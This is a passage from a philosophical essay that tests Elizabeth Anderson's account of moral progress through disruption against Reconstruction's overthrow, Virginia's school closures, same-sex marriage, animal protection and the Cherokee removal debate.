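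Mississippi's Democrats had to win the election of 1875 in a state where most people were Black. Their clubs drilled in public and rode armed to Republican meetings. At Clinton that September, Republicans invited a Democrat to debate, and he spoke for about an hour undisturbed. Soon after the Republican speaker began, a quarrel broke out and shooting followed. Over the next few days, white bands killed perhaps 30 to 50 Black people in the surrounding countryside. Elsewhere, planters and merchants agreed to refuse work, land or credit to men who voted Republican.

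Governor Adelbert Ames, a Republican, asked for federal troops. President Grant wrote that the public was "tired out with these annual autumnal outbreaks in the South", and his attorney general sent none. The Republicans received seven votes in Yazoo County, which they had carried easily two years earlier. The Democrats took the legislature and impeached Ames, who resigned.

South Carolina's Democrats copied these methods in 1876, and again two men claimed to be governor. White taxpayers paid Wade Hampton, the Democrat, and refused to pay his Republican rival, who then could not fund a government. Gene Sharp described this tactic as the withdrawal of cooperation, and it worked much as it later did against Wolfgang Kapp in Berlin. The Republican gave up his claim in April 1877, when President Hayes withdrew the soldiers guarding the statehouse.

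Planters still needed Black workers throughout these years, but this leverage did not protect the workers, because planters needed their labour and not their votes. Most freed people owned no land and bought food on credit, often from the men who wanted them to stop voting. Their labour also gave them more leverage while they had political power. In 1876 rice workers on the Combahee River in South Carolina struck against payment in scrip, which they could spend only at the planters' stores, and won with help from Black officials. In November 1887, after the Democrats had taken over, thousands of Louisiana sugar workers struck at the start of the harvest, when a stoppage would hurt planters most. White vigilantes in Thibodaux killed at least thirty Black people, and the strike collapsed.

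The campaigns of the 1870s eventually changed norms as well as governments. Mississippi adopted a new constitution in 1890 with a poll tax and a literacy test, and two years later fewer than 9,000 of its roughly 147,000 Black men of voting age were registered. Other Southern states followed. In 1891 a bill for federal supervision of elections failed in the Senate despite a Republican majority. By then many white Northerners had come to accept the end of Black suffrage, which they had once regarded as a condition of victory.

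### Massive resistance

In 1951 Barbara Johns, a sixteen-year-old pupil, led a strike at the overcrowded Black high school in Prince Edward County, Virginia. The lawsuit that followed became one of the cases in which the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia called for "massive resistance" to the ruling, and in 1956 the state legislature ordered the closing of any public school that admitted both Black and white pupils under a court order.

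In September 1958 the governor closed schools in Norfolk, Charlottesville and Warren County, which shut out nearly 13,000 pupils, most of them white. Courts struck down the closures the following January. By then many white parents wanted the schools open, and a hundred Norfolk businessmen had published an appeal to reopen them. Prince Edward County shut its whole public school system from 1959 to 1964. White families set up a private academy, which received public money for part of that time. Most of the county's roughly 1,700 Black children had no regular schooling for four years unless they left.

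This was plainly disruption, and most of it was nonviolent. It delayed integration. In 1964, little more than 1 per cent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. It also weakened the older norm that a community owes all its children an education. Virginia repealed its compulsory attendance law in 1959 so that no child would have to attend an integrated school.

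### Argument, force and the wrong causes

Much of the campaign to overthrow Reconstruction was contention by Anderson's definition. *Mechanisms of Moral Evolution*, a chapter of Sauer's (2023) book on moral progress, quotes her as counting even "riots, war, and other violent acts". White Southerners also said that outsiders had imposed Reconstruction on them, and Congress had in fact barred some former Confederates from voting. If disruption works for both the White League and Martin Luther King, its success is no evidence that the new norm is better than the old one.

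The blogger Scott Alexander made a related case for argument in *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017). He called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas violence is symmetric and favours whoever is stronger. On this view, a reformer who replaces argument with disruption gives up the one method that favours her for being right.

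Colfax supports Alexander's claim about violence. The armed men won because they had more guns and a cannon, which would have worked equally well for a just cause. But his claim that argument favors the side that is right holds only when both sides can speak and the listeners don't have too much to lose by being persuaded. Thornwell's congregation in Charleston heard many arguments about slavery, nearly all from people who lived off slave labor, and the debate at Clinton ended when the second speaker stood up.

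Disruption can therefore help argument or prevent it. When Diane Nash questioned the mayor of Nashville, the march behind her made him answer someone he could otherwise have ignored. The White League and the Mississippi clubs used disruption to exclude people from the argument, first by breaking up their meetings and later by taking away their votes. The effect doesn't depend on whether the disruption is peaceful. Prince Edward County didn't use guns to silence anyone, but it left Black children without schools after their elders had won in court.

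### Anderson's tests applied to Reconstruction and abolition

Anderson can answer the objection because she never treats success as proof. In her 2023 talk, she credits a change when learning or discovery produced it. In her lecture on free labour, she adds that biases are more likely to come to light when everyone affected can help set up an experiment in living and interpret its results. We can therefore ask whether the process behind a change reduced bias, whether the people affected took part, and whether they could live with the result.

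The overthrow does badly on bias because it returned unaccountable power to people with a large financial interest in how they judged their workers. They would have replied that the biased side was the Republicans, who lived off taxes that white landowners paid, and there was real corruption in some Republican governments, notably South Carolina's. The test of that reply is whether they applied the same standard to themselves, and they did not. When auditors found in 1890 that Mississippi's Democratic treasurer was about $315,000 short, no influential white Mississippian concluded that white men were unfit to vote.

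Abolition only partly passes the test of bias. Northern voters and British petitioners had little to lose, so they could judge slavery with less self-interest. But the members of Parliament who owned plantations voted for emancipation expecting compensation, and the Confederate states gave up slavery because they had lost the Civil War.

The overthrow fails on participation, since its purpose was to stop Black people from taking part. Black men had been a majority of the delegates at South Carolina's constitutional convention of 1868. Mississippi's convention of 1890 had one Black delegate out of 134, Isaiah Montgomery, who voted to restrict suffrage and presented this as a sacrifice for peace between the races. His vote is weak evidence of consent, because a man in his position had seen what happened to those who refused.

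Still, abolition doesn't do very well on the test of participation either. No slave had a vote in the Parliament of 1833, and no Black member sat in the Congress that passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which ended slavery in the United States in 1865. Slaves took part by leaving plantations and by fighting. Others learned a great deal about slavery from this, but the slaves had no say in the terms of emancipation. Reconstruction came closer to passing the test, though it still excluded some of its white opponents.

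The third test, as Anderson puts it in her Prindle Institute interview, is whether the consequences of the principles are satisfactory to everyone who lives under them. Durability would be the wrong test, because slavery and Jim Crow lasted far longer than Reconstruction, which lasted about ten years. After the overthrow, Black Southerners showed their dissatisfaction by leaving when they could. Thousands went from Louisiana and Mississippi to Kansas in 1879. Henry Adams, a former slave who had helped to organise the emigration, told a Senate committee that the South had fallen into the hands of "the very men that held us slaves". Some six million more left between about 1910 and 1970.

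The short duration of Reconstruction is also poor evidence that people could not live with it, because armed men ended it while many people still wanted it. In New Orleans, for example, some public schools taught Black and white pupils together from about 1871, and the historian Louis Harlan estimated that between 500 and 1,000 Black children attended them. Many white families left at first, but some came back. In December 1874, a few months after the White League's rising, gangs of white youths went from school to school throwing out pupils they thought were Black. The mixed schools survived, but in 1877, once the Democrats controlled the state, the school board separated the pupils again.

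### Whether the tests assume equality

A defender of the overthrow could accept all these facts and still reject the tests, asking why Black people's experience should count as much as white people's in deciding whether a rule works. If Anderson answers that all people are equals, she assumes the conclusion that the tests were supposed to support.

She can answer part of this charge. Doctors ask patients how they feel because patients know, and would ask even if they thought patients inferior. Similarly, anyone who claims that freed people are better off without the vote is making a claim about their lives, and needs their testimony to check it. Even a reader who does not believe in equality could use slaves' testimony to refute Fitzhugh's claim that they were happy.

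But this treats the affected people as witnesses, and Anderson wants more than that. On her contractualist view, a rule is right only if everyone under it could accept it, so each person also has something like a veto. No amount of testimony establishes such a veto. Thornwell was willing to hear that slaves suffered and to propose laws against cruelty, but still thought they had no say in whether slavery should continue. The veto raises a further difficulty, because slaveholders did not accept abolition. To keep them from blocking it, Anderson has to say that some refusals are unreasonable, and that judgement already relies on ideas about what people owe one another.

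So the tests assume some equality, though less than the critic thinks. They can expose a defence of domination that rests on false claims about the dominated, but they are of little use against someone who admits the harm and doesn't mind it.

### Can the right procedure make a change progress?

Some philosophers hope that a good procedure could do more than supply evidence. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines this hope using John Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedure. A perfect procedure always gives the right result, as when the person who cuts a cake takes the last piece. An imperfect one, such as a criminal trial, is meant to reach a result that is right for independent reasons but sometimes fails. In a pure procedure there is no independent standard, and the result is right only because people followed the rules. Rawls's example is fair betting,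 where any distribution of winnings is fair if the bets were.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher comes close to defining moral progress purely by a procedure. He imagines a conversation among everyone who might be affected, in which all have the best available information and regard one another with sympathy and as equals. A change is progressive if such conversations would continue to endorse it. A white supremacist would reject the terms of this conversation from the start, because they require treating everyone as equals.

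Kitcher also worries about what he calls false consciousness. If women have learned to accept that certain lives are not for them, they will not complain, and sympathetic men may conclude that nothing is wrong. He therefore wants societies to review such restrictions from time to time, even when nobody has challenged them. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* examines whether his procedure can explain why failing to make progress would be wrong without appealing to an outside moral standard, and leaves open whether a purely procedural account can succeed. The difficulty is serious for Mississippi in the 1890s, where few Black men complained at the polls because few could get there. An observer who knew only the number of complaints would have thought the new constitution a success.

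Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in the tradition of critical theory, also judges progress by how change happens. Fuerstein reports in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* that she sees progress as a learning process that enriches itself through experience. She considers a change regressive when it involves "a failure to learn and a reactive insulation against experience". Different societies face different problems, so on her view they will learn different things.

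Jaeggi's description of regression fits much of what white Southerners did. They had seen Black men serve as legislators and soldiers, and they refused to consider that evidence. But they learned quickly about tactics. The massacre at Colfax had led to federal indictments, and after Clinton the leaders of Mississippi's Democrats tried to keep the violence below the level that would bring in federal troops. South Carolina's Democrats then studied what had worked in Mississippi. Jaeggi could answer that they learned how to win while refusing to learn anything about whether they should win. That seems right, but it already assumes that they were working on the wrong problem.

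Sauer makes this point against Jaeggi, arguing that people can use experience to get better at terrible things, and that a change can be an improvement even if nobody learned anything from it. The abolition of slavery would be progress even if force alone had brought it about. He thinks we recognise such cases by judging the results to be better, and that Jaeggi relies on similar judgements while trying not to state them.

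Following John Stuart Mill, Sauer does propose checking those judgements by asking people who have tried both arrangements which they prefer. He says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. But France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802, using an army to do so in Guadeloupe. White Southerners who had lived under Reconstruction also preferred what came before and after it. Mill's question gives the right answer here only if one also asks the slaves and the freed people, so it needs the same premise of equality as Anderson's tests.

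In *Looking back, looking forward*, Huber doubts that any history of moral change can justify the norm that resulted. He argues, for example, that the long struggle through which human rights spread gives us no reason to accept them unless we have an independent reason to think it led to something good. He also cites the philosopher Robin Celikates, who says that Anderson neglects the economic and geopolitical causes of abolition and the resistance of slaves themselves. The criticism about resistance is hard to reconcile with her 2015 address, where resistance is central, but it is fairer to her account of the British campaign.

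Anderson's comparison with medical trials points to the most defensible position, that contention is an imperfect procedure. On this view, one can think emancipation was right even though a war produced it. But when change comes through a bad process, we can't be confident that the people who gave way have understood anything.

### Yielding and learning

White Southerners yielded in 1867, when the army registered Black voters, but most had not changed their beliefs by 1875. Concessions do sometimes change beliefs, as probably happened when white parents' objections to integrated schools fell between 1963 and 1970.

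The new rule may lead people to have experiences they would have avoided under the old one. Sauer draws on the philosopher Peter Railton, who argues that contact reduces prejudice most when people from both groups work towards a common goal and take one another's perspective. The mixed schools of New Orleans offered some contact of this kind for about six years. Most white Southerners met Black people only as their employers, and had one fewer place to meet them after Black worshippers left the biracial churches. That loss may have been small, since those churches had seated Black members apart and kept them under white control.

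A second route is through excuses. People who have given way usually want to claim a good reason for it, and Sauer, following the philosopher Jesse Summers, thinks this can improve them. If they sincerely believe the reason they give, they come under pressure to live up to it. For example, men who said that keeping women out of politics protected women had trouble defending the exclusion once it turned out to leave women more exposed to abuse.

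The need to justify segregation led South Carolina to spend heavily on Black schools, even though its governor still believed in segregation. In 1896 the Supreme Court had allowed separate facilities on the theory that they could be equal. Southern states called their facilities "separate but equal" but did not make them equal, and from the 1930s Black plaintiffs and their lawyers sued to make them do so. In 1951 Governor James Byrnes got a sales tax passed to pay for better Black schools, hoping that this would save segregation in court.

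Concessions can also give people an excuse to stop listening. Anderson says in the Prindle Institute interview that white Americans commonly answer Black complaints about policing and prisons by saying that the civil rights movement solved those problems in 1964. People who concede may also find ways to avoid living with the result, as the white families of Prince Edward County did with their academy.

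The last route is through children, who grow up with the new rule and find it normal. People who think coerced change can become moral learning hope for this, but children can come to accept a bad rule this way as well as a good one. Sauer notes that learning is only as good as the information it draws on, and that the abilities that make someone better at chess can also make a prejudice more sophisticated. Children also learn from their parents, not just from the law. In *Deep Roots* (2018), the political scientists Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen found that white Southerners in counties that had many slaves in 1860 were still more hostile to Black people's political claims than those in other counties. They attribute this partly to what families and local institutions passed down, which is plausible but hard to separate from other differences between the counties.

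After 1877 many Americans came to accept a worse norm by this route. Northern politicians had abandoned Black voters largely because they were tired of the trouble. Their children learned from historians such as William Dunning of Columbia University that giving Black men the vote had been a mistake, and that view remained standard in American universities until well into the twentieth century. From 1950 until 2021, a Louisiana state marker at Colfax carried the statement that the killings there "marked the end of carpetbag misrule in the South".

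## Same-sex marriage and animal protection: change with little labour to withhold

Same-sex marriage and animal protection are hard to explain on the strong reading of Anderson, on which disruption is necessary. Jamaica's field workers could withhold their labour, and Montgomery's bus passengers could withhold their fares. Gay Americans had much less to withhold, because they were a small minority spread across every city and trade, and many hid their sexuality at work. In December 2008, a month after California's voters banned same-sex marriage, organisers asked gay people to stay at home for "A Day Without a Gay", but the protest made little difference to business. Animals cannot organise at all. Yet gay Americans won the right to marry, and laws against cruelty to animals are two centuries old.

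### How opinion on same-sex marriage changed

Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid. In 1996, 27 per cent said yes. Support first passed half in 2011, at 53 per cent, and was 60 per cent in May 2015, a month before the Supreme Court gave same-sex couples the right to marry in every state. It peaked at 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 and had fallen to 65 per cent by May 2026. The early figures are rough, because people were more likely to say yes if the interviewer had already asked about gay rights. In 2004, support was 42 per cent in a poll with such questions and between 32 and 36 per cent in polls without them.

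The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, compared the change in attitudes to same-sex marriage with changes in other attitudes in two long-running American surveys. He found that no other attitude had changed more or faster.

The recent decline in support for same-sex marriage is mostly among Republicans. Their support fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), while 87 per cent of Democrats were in favour in both years. Some of the fall may reflect changes in who calls themselves a Republican. But if many Republicans did change their minds within four years, their earlier support probably depended partly on what their party's leaders were saying at the time.

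Straight Americans never lost the power to enforce the old rule. Between 1998 and 2012, voters in about thirty states used that power to write bans on same-sex marriage into their constitutions. Many then changed their minds while they could still win such votes. Maine's voters struck down a same-sex marriage law in 2009 and approved one three years later, after volunteers went door to door talking to undecided people. This counts directly against the strong reading. It fits the weak reading much better, because straight people gave up no money or labour when gay couples married.

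### Coming out

In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) credits this change to an organised movement, a critical part of which was gay people's decision to come out to relatives, neighbours and colleagues who already trusted them. She does not treat disruption as the main cause. Reason's *When the Political Became the Personal, Gay Rights Triumphed* quotes Barney Frank, who in 1987 became the first member of Congress to come out voluntarily, giving similar advice. He thought coming out did more for gay rights than writing to a congressman.

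The interview also mentions Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote in 1986 when the Supreme Court upheld state laws against gay sex. While deciding, he told one of his clerks that he had never met a homosexual. The clerk was gay but did not tell him. Powell later said that he had probably made a mistake in the case. Nobody can know whether he would have voted differently if the clerk had spoken, but he voted under the mistaken belief that he had never met a gay person.

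Coming out is often a form of claim-making. A son who tells his parents that he is gay is usually asking them for something, if only to go on treating him as their son. He also has some leverage, since they may lose him if they refuse. Piven's idea that people depend on one another can cover affection as well as work. But this leverage often failed, and many parents threw their children out. And if any tension within a family counted as disruption, almost no moral change could be evidence against Anderson's theory.

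Rosenfeld used *Newsweek* surveys to show that the share of Americans with openly gay friends or relatives grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, and concluded that this contact influenced opinion. But people come out first to those they expect to be tolerant, so tolerance may explain the contact. The sociologist Daniel DellaPosta partly answered this objection in 2018, using a survey of the same people repeated several times between 2006 and 2010. Those who knew a gay person at the start moved further towards supporting same-sex marriage than those who did not.

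### Conversations at the door

Experiments can separate the effect of a conversation from the reasons people have it. The first famous experiment of this sort, published in the journal *Science* in 2014, was a fraud. It claimed that one short talk with a canvasser could change opinions on same-sex marriage for months. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to repeat it and found that the data looked wrong. The journal retracted the study in 2015, and Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) notes that the study's first author had admitted to falsifying some details.

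Broockman and Kalla (2016) then ran a real experiment with the same organisation, the Los Angeles LGBT Center, about transgender people rather than marriage. Miami-Dade County in Florida had just banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners expected a backlash. The researchers recruited 1,825 voters through a seemingly unrelated online survey and assigned half to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. Of these voters, 501 came to the door.

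The conversations lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters what they thought of the law and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how this resembled what transgender people go through. Afterwards, these voters rated their feelings towards transgender people about 10 points higher than the recycling group did, on a scale of 0 to 100. By comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

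The effect on acceptance was still there three months later. Support for the law also rose, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but the difference appeared only after the survey explained what "transgender" meant.

This experiment involved no disruption. Canvassers who were not transgender also changed people's minds, so the effect did not depend on a demand from the people the prejudice harms. However, the experiment is poor evidence for the power of argument by itself, since voters spent much of the conversation on their own experiences. In a 2020 follow-up on attitudes to immigrants, Kalla and Broockman found that conversations using only arguments had no effect. When canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging one another, attitudes improved slightly, and the improvement lasted at least four months. These results fit Anderson's doubts about argument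 better than her emphasis on disruption.

The Miami experiment also relied on unusually willing people, since fewer than 3 per cent of the invited voters completed the first survey. Doorstep campaigns reach far fewer people than national politics does. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who think changing one's gender is morally acceptable fell from 46 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2026.

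### ACT UP

Contact cannot explain why so many people came out when they did. Garretson, in *The Path to Gay Rights*, traces this to activism during the AIDS epidemic, especially by ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), which activists founded in New York in March 1987. By the end of 1990, AIDS had killed about 100,000 Americans.

ACT UP was as disruptive as any movement Anderson discusses. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters besieged the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters near Washington to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In September 1989 seven members slipped into the New York Stock Exchange and chained themselves to a balcony to protest the price of AZT, then the only approved drug against HIV. The manufacturer cut the price by a fifth within days.

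People with AIDS could also withhold one kind of cooperation, because researchers can't test a drug without patients who follow instructions. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes patients who had chemists check whether their pills were placebos, or who shared their pills with other patients, which could ruin a trial. Some ACT UP members also taught themselves virology and statistics, and by 1990 scientists were giving activists seats on committees that planned federal trials. Disruption made officials and scientists listen, and the activists' competence then gave them reasons to keep listening, which is close to what Anderson predicts.

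All of this was about medicine, though, and Garretson's explanation of how it affected attitudes to gay people is less direct. He argues that activists pushed journalists and political leaders to take AIDS and gay rights seriously. In his account, gay people who saw the coverage felt less isolated, so more of them came out, and straight people changed their views after getting to know them. The earlier dissertation *Changing Media, Changing Minds* puts more weight on the coverage itself, and includes an experiment in which people who saw gay men and lesbians in the media became more accepting.

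The timing fits this account. The share of Americans who told Gallup that gay relations should be legal fell from 44 per cent in 1985 to about a third over the next two years, as fear of AIDS spread, and recovered to 47 per cent in 1989. But each step in the chain could have had other causes. Democratic candidates began to court gay voters, and television writers created more gay characters. Some ACT UP protests also made enemies, as disruptive tactics often do. Even many gay leaders condemned the members who interrupted Mass at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York in December 1989. ACT UP probably influenced opinion a good deal, but the evidence for its effect on drug policy is much more direct.

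### What the courts changed

Couples were suing for the right to marry before most gay rights organisations thought it wise. Three couples in Hawaii won an early ruling in 1993, and Congress responded in 1996 with a law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. In June 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the remaining laws against gay sex, and in November the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the state must let same-sex couples marry. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls fell from 39 per cent in June to 31 per cent in December, which may have been a backlash against the two rulings.

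In the longer run, the Massachusetts ruling let people see how same-sex marriage worked in practice. Twelve years of court rulings and state laws followed before the national decision, and by 2025 there were more than 800,000 married same-sex couples (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux 2026, *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*). Opponents had predicted that the change would weaken marriage for everyone, but a 2024 review by RAND, a research institute, found no sign of harm to marriages between men and women. The philosopher Julia Hermann argues in Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* that new practices give people new moral insights as well as putting old ones into effect. In this case, people who had worried about the consequences could see that their own marriages had not changed.

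Before the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested how predictions of the decision affected opinion. They gave more than 1,600 people an article saying either that the court would probably rule for same-sex marriage or that it probably would not, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. People who read the favourable forecast thought other Americans were more supportive, and became more supportive themselves.

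The real ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the decision. After the ruling, respondents thought more of their fellow citizens supported same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change. This was true of both liberals and conservatives, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* Gallup's figures fit this result. Support was 60 per cent in May 2015 and 58 per cent in July, a difference well within the margin of error.

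This matters for Tam's objection that shared expectations hold a norm in place. Private dissenters can apparently learn from a ruling that they are not alone, even if it persuades nobody else. Over several years, it may also change attitudes. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study which found that bias against gay people fell faster after states legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose in states where the Supreme Court imposed it. The data came from volunteers who took tests on a website, so they may not represent each state's population, but the contrast suggests that people learn less from a rule when outsiders force it on them.

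### Animals, children and the right to be heard

Unlike gay people, animals and very young children cannot speak for themselves or campaign for change, yet both have gained a good deal from others. A dominated group's own resistance is therefore not the only way it can gain.

Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. In 1822 Richard Martin, an Irish member of Parliament, secured a law against beating or ill-treating horses, cattle and sheep. Two years later, Martin, Wilberforce and others founded a society to enforce it, and in 1835 Parliament banned bull-baiting and cockfighting. In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described factory farming to the British public, and the government set up an inquiry within months. The European Union banned the barren battery cage for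 laying hens from 2012.

Philosophers have responded to argument too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* notes that a growing number think the differences between humans and other animals cannot justify denying animals moral consideration.

Animals can supply some of the information that Anderson wants from the people a rule harms. In the 1970s the zoologist Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that were used to cages tended to choose the cage at first, then switched to the run once they had tried it. A fugitive slave's escape gave similar evidence about plantation life. But hens cannot make anyone look at the result, and Dawkins had to think of running the experiment.

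All this has so far achieved little for farmed animals. According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, farmers slaughtered more than 80 billion land animals in 2023, most of them chickens. The world produces about five times as much meat as it did in 1961. In the United States, about 40 per cent of laying hens lived outside cages in 2024, up from 12 per cent in 2016, though most of these birds still lived in crowded barns. About a third of Americans told Gallup in 2015 that animals should have the same rights as people, but in 2023 only 4 per cent called themselves vegetarian and 1 per cent vegan.

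Children have done better than animals. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and sent inspectors to check. In 1842 a royal commission published interviews with children who worked in coal mines. Sarah Gooder, aged eight, who spent her days opening and closing a door underground, told the commission, "I have to trap without a light and I'm scared." Parliament then banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground. Unlike a pit pony, Sarah could describe what the mine did to her, but she had not organised anyone or demanded a law. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children worldwide were in child labour in 2024, down from 246 million in 2000.

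### What Anderson can reply

Anderson can say that her theory does not cover animals. In the Prindle Institute interview, she limits it to the part of morality concerned with what we owe each other, and to principles that "we can will together". Hens take no part in willing principles, so gains for hens are not a counterexample to her theory.

This saves the theory from contradiction but fits awkwardly with what she had written about animals. In *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, Anderson (2005) holds that animals have rights but rejects a common argument for them. The argument is that babies and people with severe dementia have rights though they cannot reason, so animals with similar capacities must have the same rights. In her view, rights also depend on how a creature can live with us. For example, a child who will never speak better than a toddler has a right to language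 lessons because humans need language to live together, but a parrot with the same ability does not, because parrots live perfectly well without it.

She also thinks it matters whether a creature can adjust to others' interests. A dog or horse can learn what people expect and respond to them, which makes a kind of cooperation possible. Rats in a kitchen cannot, and she thinks this is why we may drive them out, though not torture them for fun.

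The essay offers a different explanation of why animals gained protection. Hunters and herders had to kill animals to live, and according to the essay, the chance to treat most animals morally came "only lately". On this account, animals gained protection because many humans had less need to exploit them, whereas a group with leverage gains because others need what it can withhold.

But once she grants that animals have rights, people can wrong them, and people who eat animals have an interest in believing that they are not wronging them. Human power over animals is as unaccountable as a master's power over slaves. Her theory therefore predicts that people will be severely biased about how they treat animals, and it offers animals no way to correct that bias. She cannot set children aside so easily either, since what adults owe a child is surely part of what people owe each other.

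Anderson could also point out that advocates use disruption on animals' behalf. In 1980 Henry Spira, a former union activist who had taken part in the civil rights movement, asked in a full-page newspaper advertisement how many rabbits the cosmetics company Revlon blinded for beauty's sake. After protests and the threat of a boycott, Revlon gave $750,000 for research into alternatives to animal testing. The company depended on its customers, much as the planters had depended on British buyers of sugar.

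This reply works for campaigns like Spira's, though Martin's law of 1822 did not need such a campaign. It also drops Anderson's requirement that people wronged by a rule take part themselves. Animals cannot correct their advocates in the way that Black abolitionists corrected white ones.

Her best reply is that protection granted by others tends to go only as far as they find convenient. Martin's law was used mostly against carters and drovers. The clergyman Sydney Smith had already complained in 1809 that reformers prosecuted the cruel amusements of the poor and left the sports of the rich alone. Parliament did not ban hunting foxes with dogs in England and Wales until 2004. American law is also selective. Most states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws, and the federal law on humane slaughter does not protect poultry, although chickens are more than nine in ten of the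 land animals Americans slaughter.

Animal Charity Evaluators suggest that modern societies' stake in animal farming resembles Britain's stake in slavery in the late eighteenth century, since many people profited from each but few thought that ending it would ruin society. In the American South, by contrast, many white people did expect ruin. If the comparison with Britain is right, advocates for animals might succeed as the British abolitionists did. However, Britons could keep eating sugar after abolishing slavery, whereas ending animal farming would change most people's daily meals.

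The reply from convenience explains the limits of animal protection well, but it does not show that animals' inability to protest causes those limits. People's appetite for cheap meat alone might explain them, and slaveholders defended their interests just as stubbornly against people who could speak. Voters also sometimes accept a burden for animals' sake. In 2018, 63 per cent of Californians who voted on the question backed a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures, despite opponents' warnings that food prices would rise.

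## Cherokee removal and the Bahrain strikes: protest by people the rulers could do without

The Cherokee could argue for themselves. In the late 1820s about 16,000 of them lived on land that Georgia and three neighbouring states claimed. Most farmed, and a few owned plantations and slaves. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, and in February 1828 they started a newspaper, the *Cherokee Phoenix*, in English and in a script that a Cherokee named Sequoyah had invented. If people win a hearing by showing that they are worthy and united, the Cherokee should have won one.

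Georgia wanted the Cherokee's land. In 1802 it had given up its claims further west in return for a federal promise to obtain the Indian land within its borders, peaceably and on reasonable terms. In December 1828 the state legislature voted to extend Georgia's laws over Cherokee territory. A year later it declared Cherokee laws void and barred Indians from testifying in cases that involved white people. By then prospectors were finding gold on Cherokee land. President Andrew Jackson told the Cherokee to submit to Georgia or move west of the Mississippi, and his supporters introduced a bill in Congress to pay for the move.

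### The argument in Congress

Senator Theodore Frelinghuysen of New Jersey led the opposition to the removal bill. In a six-hour *Speech in Congress* in April 1830, he started from a premise he thought nobody now seriously denied, "that the Indians are men". He did not think them the equals of white people, but he argued that they had held their land since before Britain existed as a state, and that the United States had made treaties with them as the land's owners. He proposed to amend the bill so that the government would protect the tribes where they were until they chose to leave, and would keep dealing with them by treaty.

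Frelinghuysen's best argument relied on Georgia's own conduct. In 1825 the Creeks, neighbours of the Cherokee, had signed a treaty giving up all their land in Georgia, and the state's governor had insisted that it was binding. Frelinghuysen pointed out that the state had thereby explained very clearly what an Indian treaty obliges people to do. Having used a treaty to gain land, it could hardly ignore treaties that protected other people's land. Peleg Sprague gave a longer history in *Speech of Mr. Sprague, of Maine*, which the *Cherokee Phoenix* reprinted. He went back to a royal proclamation of 1763 that ordered settlers off any land the Indians had not sold.

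Supporters of removal did not reject the principle of justice. In *Speech of Mr. Forsyth, of Georgia*, John Forsyth told the Senate that he had always felt "the strongest anxiety to do justice to the Indian tribes". Jackson and his allies claimed that the tribes would die out if they stayed among white settlers, so moving them was a kindness. Like Thornwell's defence of slavery, this argument kept the moral principle but relied on different claims about the facts. In the House, Edward Everett tried to correct the supporters' picture of removal. He said in *Speech of Mr. Everett of Massachusetts* that they imagined warriors and young hunters marching through the forest, when whole families would have to go, including the old.

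A correspondent in the *Cherokee Phoenix* thought that Frelinghuysen had demolished the case for the bill, but still feared that the Senate would pass it. The Senate did so by 28 votes to 19, and the House followed in May by 102 to 97. According to the historian Daniel Walker Howe, members from slave states voted 61 to 15 for removal, and members from free states voted 82 to 41 against it. Argument was again most persuasive to people who had little to gain from removal. The bill would have failed without the extra seats that Southern states held because the Constitution counted three-fifths of their slaves. Loyalty to Jackson's party explains many of the Northern votes in favour.

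### Petitions, a court victory and the removal

The debate in Congress was mostly white men talking about Indians, but the Cherokee also pressed their own claims. John Ross, their elected principal chief, went to Washington year after year with petitions. Elias Boudinot, who edited the *Phoenix*, and John Ridge, another young leader, lectured to large audiences in Northern cities. Among white supporters, the educator Catharine Beecher started what was probably the first national petition campaign by American women, which gathered nearly 1,500 women's signatures.

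They also had federal law on their side. An act of 1802 regulated dealings with the tribes and restricted settlers' access to tribal land. In February 1831 Frelinghuysen moved that the Senate ask Jackson whether he had fully complied with the act. Jackson replied that it did not apply where a state had extended its own laws over Indian land.

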